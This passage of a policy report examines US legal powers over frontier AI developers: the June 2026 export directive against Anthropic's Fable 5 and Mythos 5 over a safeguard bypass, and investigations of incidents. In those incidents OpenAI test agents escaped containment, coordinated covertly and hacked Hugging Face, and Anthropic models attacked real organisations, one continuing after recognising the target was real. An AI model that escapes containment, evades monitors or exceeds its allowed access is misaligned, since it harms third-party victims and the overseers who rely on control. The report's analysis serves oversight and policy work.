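The NSA Director can issue binding security instructions for national security systems. If the military ran a model on a classified network, the director could require changes to its configuration or perhaps have it disconnected. That authority may affect the model's developer as a supplier, but the director can't use it to demand records about the company's commercial chatbot.

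The NSA's surveillance powers exist to collect foreign intelligence. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court must generally find probable cause that an American company is a foreign power or an agent of one before the government can conduct electronic surveillance of it inside the United States. Careless testing of an AI model would fall far short of that standard. Court orders can also require communications companies to help collect a target's messages. Such an order might conceivably cover a foreign spy's conversations with a chatbot, but the government would learn what the spy typed and very little about how the developer tests its models or why one malfunctioned.

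### Other agencies with binding powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a general power to question AI developers. Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) is one of the few subpoena powers that belong to the president, who can use it to obtain records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when the information is needed to carry out the act. President Biden relied on the act in an October 2023 order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, the protection of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

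Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the military could get the supplies it needed. The act is better suited to investigating whether foreign spies could steal a model the military depends on than to finding out why a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous medical advice. Section 705 also does not let the president stop a model's release, and it expires unless Congress periodically renews it.

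The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the most practice at getting information from technology companies. Section 6(b) of its founding statute (15 U.S.C. 46) lets it order companies to answer written questions about their business, even when it doesn't suspect a violation. It can also issue subpoenas under section 9 (15 U.S.C. 49) and civil investigative demands under section 20 (15 U.S.C. 57b-1). The latter can require documents, written answers or testimony. In September 2025 the commission used section 6(b) to question seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

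The FTC protects consumers and competition. If a developer falsely told customers that outside experts had tested a model, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A developer that made no such claim and lost control of a model in its own laboratory would be a harder case, though the FTC might argue that the company's security was so poor that it was unfair to the people harmed. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. It also has no classified benchmark and few people who could judge whether a model is dangerous.

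Criminal investigators can go further. With a judge's approval, they can search an office and seize servers, and a grand jury can compel documents and testimony. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under 18 U.S.C. 1030 and other laws. But investigators need evidence of a crime. Hacking offenses generally require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so an engineer who misconfigured a test environment may not have committed one.

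A criminal case is also a poor way to learn from an accident. Employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, although the Supreme Court noted in *Morton Salt* that corporations have no such right. Grand jury evidence is normally secret, so prosecutors who learned that a common testing tool had a dangerous flaw might have trouble telling other developers about it before the case ended.

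Committees of Congress can issue subpoenas too, under the rules of the House and Senate. According to Gibson Dunn's *The Power to Investigate*, courts very rarely review these subpoenas before Congress tries to enforce them. A committee can ask about almost anything Congress might legislate on, so it could question a developer about an incident that no agency is responsible for. But it can't fine the company or block a model, and few committees have staff who could interpret a training log. The majority party also decides whom to question, which can make an inquiry look partisan.

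The government can also put pressure on a company as a customer. In early 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation on August 27, finding that the department had violated the company's First and Fifth Amendment rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court upheld the other, which lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. These designations concern what the government and its contractors buy, and don't give anyone the power to examine a model.

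### How the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. An exporter of a controlled item may need a license. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

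BIS can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

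On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

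Relations were already poor for reasons beyond the company's dispute with the Defense Department. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

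Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said the subject came up on a call Amazon had scheduled about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

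Senior officials spent much of June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that they had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a series of calls that the bypass was narrow and much less serious than one that defeated all the safeguards. The two sides disagree about how much warning the company got. An administration official told Axios that talks had begun early that day and lasted for hours, while an Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

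Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

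### The legal basis of the directive

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

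The second ground matches the government's stated worry, since a model that is unusually good at hacking would interest a foreign military intelligence service. But the regulation covers particular countries and uses, while the directive required a license for any foreign national to use Fable, regardless of their country or purpose.

A bigger problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only the answer crosses the border. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the underlying technology or code was not transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access under export controls. As Mayer Brown pointed out, this suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the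 power to control it.

The department could reply that foreign rivals can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule excludes the finished, runnable version of a program even though people can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein (2026) offered the government a better argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Export rules define technology broadly enough that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, might themselves count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably catch them. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, which placed the license requirement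 on the models themselves.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote before the letter's text became public. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On the points that later became public, Bullock seems closer to right, at least about a ban on all foreign nationals.

No court has ruled on the question. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore make the same threat again, and the next company will have to decide overnight whether to risk prosecution over an untested legal theory.

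Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, did not rule out export controls. Although it provides for a voluntary system and does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, it includes a standard clause preserving any authority that departments already have by law.

### CAISI's part in the decision

Herrera and Nolan's account of the decision is mostly about Bessent, Lutnick and the White House, and CAISI hardly appears in it. Transformer reported that officials had briefed Chris Fall, then the center's director, on the model's capabilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. Fall also held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Transformer concluded that the center's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

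CAISI has a larger role in the official account. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications, had not gone through an interagency review of the letter, and said the law didn't require one.

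Kessler's answer doesn't show that CAISI recommended the directive. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and improved versions of Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that's accurate, CAISI probably didn't think the original safeguards justified shutting the model down. CAISI hasn't published its findings, so outsiders can't check Kessler's account or Anthropic's.

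### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the government had described only one potential bypass, verbally. The bypass essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow bypass, arguing that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

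Anthropic later published more evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

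Anthropic had an interest in these results, but others shared its view. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government's case rests largely on anonymous officials and on David Sacks, a presidential adviser, who said the bypass made a cyberweapon operable. The government never published its evidence. Based on public information, Amazon's finding looks too minor to justify a worldwide shutdown, though officials may have had classified information that supported one.

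A better argument for the government's impatience is that officials might reasonably want the developer of a model this capable to pause access first and argue later. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that pausing access while it fixed the problem would have avoided the episode. But officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and no legal means of ordering a short pause while someone assessed it.

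Anthropic's statement said the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The government's letter fell well short of that, because it was kept secret, stated no standard of evidence and gave no right of appeal. Four House members, two from each party, raised similar concerns on June 18 in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Their request had no legal force. It put 12 questions to Lutnick, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them against the same standard.

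### How the government lifted the controls

The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed organizations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license, but Fable remained offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

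On June 30, he lifted the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding requests.

Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to a copy of the letter that Frenkel and Swanson saw for the New York Times. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) noted that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented Legion LegalTech in its lawsuit, but the firm's description of the letter's terms is consistent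 with the press reports.

Anthropic thus accepted something like a duty to report problems, which neither center could have imposed. The duty applies only to Anthropic, its exact terms are secret, and the penalty for breaking it is the return of the export controls.

The episode also shows that export controls are an imprecise safety tool. They stopped a release only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept selling Fable to American criminals. The controls would probably do little about open-weight models either, since the regulations exempt software that is already widely available. The 2018 act lets the Commerce Department issue subpoenas and demand records to enforce export controls, but CAISI can't use that power to find out why a model misbehaved.

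### Whether companies share more when they are not under threat

Supporters of voluntary access argue that companies are more open with a partner than with an agency that might punish them. An engineer helping CAISI might mention a strange result that nobody had asked about, but under subpoena would probably have a lawyer in the room and say as little as possible.

CAISI's experience gives this some support, since developers have let it test unreleased models and turned off safeguards for it. The Associated Press reported in June that Anthropic helped intelligence agencies look for flaws in sensitive government systems. A legal demand might have produced a copy of the model but would have been a poor way to get that kind of help. Companies also told the NSA and CAISI about their unexpected progress on breaking encryption, a subject on which the government might not have known what to ask.

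The June directive makes the argument harder to assess, because developers have cooperated under an obvious threat ever since. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questioned how voluntary the review of new models could be after the government had restricted Anthropic's. Kessler in effect answered that question in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

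The timing suggests that the directive helped make Anthropic more cooperative. When it announced Fable's return, the company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside the evaluators and computing power for joint research. Some of this built on nearly two years of earlier work, and Anthropic might have offered the rest anyway.

It may also have made developers more careful about what they reveal. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that it had received approval to deploy the model, but this did not protect the company three days later. Other developers might conclude that it is safer to give CAISI only what it asks for, or not to put awkward test results in writing. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched", according to Herrera and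 Nolan. A company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may now hesitate to tell federal officials.

These drawbacks come mainly from a threat that nobody can predict. A legal duty to provide specific information, with known limits and a judge to settle disputes, would be less frightening than a letter that can shut down a product the same evening. Companies could still volunteer more than the law required. The FTC has had subpoena power for over a century, and companies still answer many of its questions without a subpoena.

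Voluntary access works best before a release, when the developer wants its model tested and can benefit from the results. After a serious incident, the same developer may face lawsuits, angry customers and a falling share price, and its lawyers will have good reasons to keep the most damaging records private. The Supreme Court made a similar point about inquiries by Congress, observing that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Authorities*).

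## How AI incidents are reported and investigated today

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested left a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nearly everything the public knows about the incident comes from those two companies and outside investigators who worked with OpenAI's permission. No federal agency seems to have published its own account, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to give one.

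### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how good several models were at hacking, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They left messages for one another on an internal software service, found a way onto the internet, and eventually got into Hugging Face's servers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this.

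Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the shared messages and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's own reconstruction recovered about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that the platform might hold solutions to the test. The only opened customer content they found was five datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests.

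| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. |
| **July 5–8** | OpenAI opens a security incident because the agents have crashed the software service. It rebuilds the service and restarts the tests. |
| **July 9–13** | Agents get out again and break into Hugging Face. |
| **July 16** | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
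| **July 19–20** | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to the agents and, a day later, to the connection with Hugging Face. |
| **July 21** | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible. |
| **August 26** | OpenAI publishes a technical report. Two outside groups publish their own report the same day. |

Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with help from AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company initially tried to analyze the attack with frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved malware. The company then used GLM, the Chinese open-weight model family that includes the model CAISI assessed that same month.

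Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says its own monitoring detected the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that, according to Reuters' sources, OpenAI didn't notice until after someone had notified the FBI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI states that the company itself claims to have learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it. These versions may be partly compatible, since OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's public announcement. OpenAI's internal records would probably settle the matter, but the company hasn't published most of them.

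OpenAI investigated its own conduct. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check the findings, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behavior in AI, separately examined why the models had acted as they did. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the two groups would publish the terms of their engagement and the scope of their evaluation. This is much better than a purely internal review, although the groups could study only what OpenAI let them see.

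OpenAI's report is fairly candid. The company admitted that it had not run its monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on the tests in question. It calculated that they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that training had probably rewarded some of the behavior that led to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted this finding. A company mainly interested in protecting itself could have left these points out. Still, outsiders can't check the timing estimate without the underlying logs.

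The federal government had only a small visible role in this. The FBI received a report, and CAISI may have learned more in private through its agreement with OpenAI. In January 2025, the administration had dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which used to review major hacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington in the last week of July, but Axios described his purpose as getting the company's latest model out quickly.

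### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar. The review began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The earliest dated from April.

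In each case, Anthropic asked the model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment. They found real systems and mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

The most serious case involved Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and continued after it recognized that the system was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded, including one that belonged to a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it recognized what it had done.

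Anthropic identified all three cases by July 24, notified the victims on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it reached had not noticed the break-ins and learned of them only because Anthropic investigated and told them. This is good evidence that voluntary disclosure can work, but it also suggests that some victims of other incidents still don't know they were affected.

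The company later widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four cases happened in environments built by the same partner. An investigator looking only at Anthropic might have missed this partner's other customers, and a company generally cannot examine a competitor's test records.

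### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI had already paused some training over the summer to tighten its security. On September 20, another research model escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's summary of California's complaint. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

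The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. Its November report, *Managing frontier AI risk*, said that a central system could now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That system alone would not have solved the September problem, because most of the two hours apparently passed before anyone gave an order.

OpenAI decided how long to pause, what to fix, when its models were safe enough to run again and when to tell people. It did not need outside approval to restart. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi credited OpenAI with responding much faster than before, but complained that it had buried the news in Friday afternoon announcements.

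### How much the companies control

In all of these cases, the company whose model caused the problem decided which records to examine, what to publish and when. Hugging Face limited OpenAI's control somewhat, because it had its own logs and had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. But a victim's logs mainly show what the agents did on its own servers, not what the model was trained to do, which warnings staff ignored or who decided to restart the tests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had to ask OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reported.

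A review can miss incidents outside the records it searches. Anthropic's first review was large, but it covered only cybersecurity tests with possible internet access, and a wider review found another case. A separate incident, in which one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18, went undetected for 72 days. That figure comes from TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. He also wrote that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by Gemini. His company sells help with such incidents, so he has some interest in making the problem look bad, but long delays are plausible when developers search old records.

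Companies also classify their own incidents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that the models' own misaligned behavior had driven it. Anthropic described its three cases as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That is reasonable for a test in which the company gave its models false information, but it fits less well with Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. The classification matters because developers would respond to an operational failure by improving test environments and to an alignment failure by changing how they train models.

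OpenAI set its own criteria for warning outsiders. On September 25 it said it had notified dozens of third parties, including government bodies, and would generally withhold their names. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* relayed press reports that the Commerce and Education Departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among those affected. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, therefore seems to have learned from OpenAI about misaligned activity by the company's models on the department's websites.

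There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A victim may not want attackers to know that its defenses failed, and a detailed transcript can serve as instructions for another attack. Anthropic said it held back most of its transcripts to protect victims. It promised to release one in redacted form and was arranging for METR to review all of them. An investigator bound by confidentiality could examine such records without publishing them, which would protect victims while allowing someone outside the company to judge the evidence.

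On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Because the institute had run the test, it had its own records and did not need to wait for the developer to disclose the incident. The incident also shows that government testers can lose control of a model, so a reporting rule should probably apply to them too.

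### The October 2026 guidance

On October 16, CAISI, AISC and CISA responded to the summer's events with ten practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Their document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits its operator set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

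The practices cover five stages. Before a test, operators should give agents only the access they need, assume that the agents will find any flaw, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk. During the test, operators should watch for agents that go outside their limits, for instance with decoys that only an escaped agent would touch. If something goes wrong, they should shut the test down and preserve the model and its environment for investigators. They should check that their containment works before restarting.

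The last stage is reporting. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says organizations should meet any existing legal duties, voluntarily tell CAISI and AISC about control incidents and near-misses, and, where appropriate, inform the public as early as feasible.

If OpenAI had followed these practices in May, it might have told the two centers about the message board and the unauthorized internet access weeks before the attack. CAISI's experts might have recognized the danger that OpenAI's security leaders missed. The recovery practices would also have been useful on July 8, when the company restarted its tests without understanding how the agents had gotten out.

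The document is not binding. The legal duties it mentions come from other laws, and NSA (2026) said only that the agencies "strongly encourage" organizations to adopt the practices. A government contract could make the practices compulsory for a supplier, and a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful developer does. But a company that ignores them faces no penalty from the centers. If it sends CAISI a one-paragraph summary, the center can ask for more detail but can't require it.

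The definition is also open to dispute. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. The Hugging Face attack clearly qualifies as a control incident, since no one told the agents to attack that company. Anthropic's cases are less clear, because the company had told its models to break into something and set no limits on where they could look. A developer could avoid reporting such a case by arguing that its model had followed instructions.

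The Mitiga executive objected that the document is written for AI developers and largely ignores the organizations their agents break into. The criticism is fair, although the practices do include coordinating with affected parties. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main guide to handling cyber incidents, possibly with a separate part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways, and to examine what information organizations should share. Congress has not created a central database of AI incidents, though Senator Mark Warner has proposed one.

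### The federal law on cyber incidents

The closest thing to a federal reporting duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), which covers organizations in sectors such as energy, health care, finance and information technology. They must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

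CIRCIA also lets CISA subpoena an organization that it believes has failed to report. CISA must first request the information, and can issue a subpoena if it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours. The Attorney General can go to court to enforce the subpoena. The law encourages prompt reporting by limiting how regulators can use a voluntary or timely report against the organization that submitted it, but CISA can share information it obtains by subpoena with regulators and prosecutors.

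These duties begin only when a final rule from CISA takes effect. The agency proposed one in April 2024, missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then moved its target to May 2026. The proposed rule would generally cover companies in the listed sectors that are too large to count as small businesses, along with some smaller ones.

Even with that rule in force, CIRCIA would have done little in the Hugging Face case. It requires the organization that experiences an incident to report it. Hugging Face might well have had to report, but it had already found and announced the intrusion. OpenAI would not have had to report that its model had attacked another organization. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and OpenAI might have had to report that. However, it's unclear whether a compromised research system would count as a substantial incident.

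The 72-hour clock also starts too late to help when a company fails to notice or understand what is happening. OpenAI made its public statement about two days after its July 19 alert, so it would have met the deadline. The much longer delay came before the alert, since one team had seen the warning signs in late May. A duty to report near-misses might have covered those earlier signs, but CIRCIA has no such duty, and the company would still have had to recognize the signs as important.

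A CIRCIA report would also leave out information that an AI investigator would want. It describes how an attacker got in, which systems were affected and what the attacker did there, but not how the developer trained the model, what the model's reasoning showed or which monitors were switched off. CISA's subpoena power exists to get a report that an organization should have filed, so CISA probably couldn't use it to examine a developer whose model was the attacker.

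### State laws and the proposed Defense Department program

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with frontier models directly. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident:

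- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that results in death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring

The last kind doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

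The Hugging Face attack was the best-known dangerous incident at a frontier developer in the first year of the law, which was written specifically for such incidents. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The attack involved a loss of control, but nobody died or was injured. It arguably belonged in the last category anyway, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions.

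A report would have added little. It needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, and OpenAI published far more than that within six weeks. The public would not see the report either, because the state will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect the same month, sets a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours, but it was not in force in July.

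State attorneys general have gone further because they can investigate companies under general laws. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one at the end of September as part of an inquiry into other incidents besides the attack on Hugging Face (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

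California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to his complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when he filed the suit, according to IBTimes UK, which also noted that the larger number does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. Many of the incidents may have been minor, and the company's counting method could explain some of the difference. The public learned the larger figure through a state investigation, not from OpenAI's own reports.

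The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the allegation is accurate, it shows that a subpoena can be slow to produce results against a company with good lawyers. It also shows the drawback of leaving investigations to prosecutors, since anything OpenAI tells California could become evidence against it.

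An AI incident program has also been proposed for the Defense Department, presumably to collect reports about AI that the military uses or buys. It could be useful if, for example, an agent on a military network deleted files that nobody had told it to touch. It probably would not have covered the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's research model was not a military system and the victim was a private company.

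### The Super Intelligence Force

Part of the Super Intelligence Force's mandate is to review how AI companies report breaches. The federal interagency group is due to report by about February 1, 2027, and seems to have published no findings so far.

The group can recommend new duties but cannot create them. Without a statute giving it subpoena power, it will have to rely on what companies volunteer and what its member agencies can already obtain. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI's agents interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, so federal agencies can supply some evidence of their own. The group could compare those agencies' logs with what OpenAI told the agencies. It could also ask the company which of its 80 or more losses of control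 it had left out of its public reports, and why.

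## Bills that would give the two centers more power

Congress could strengthen the two centers by giving them more money, making developers hand over their models, or letting an official block a model's release. Lawmakers, AI companies and think tanks have proposed combinations of these measures. None had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

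### Senator Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced his bill on July 21, 2026, the same day OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), the bill was part of a set of AI proposals he had made central to his reelection campaign.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require companies to give AISC access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. That access would include the model's weights and the files and software needed to run it, so the NSA could test the model on its own computers. The agency could also try removing the model's refusals, as someone who stole the weights would, without waiting for the developer to supply a special version.

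The bill defines a frontier model as any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition is much broader than the scope of Executive Order 14409, which concerns only cyber capabilities, and it does not exempt open-weight models. But the duty applies only to models that a company puts on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so the bill would not have required the company to show it to anyone.

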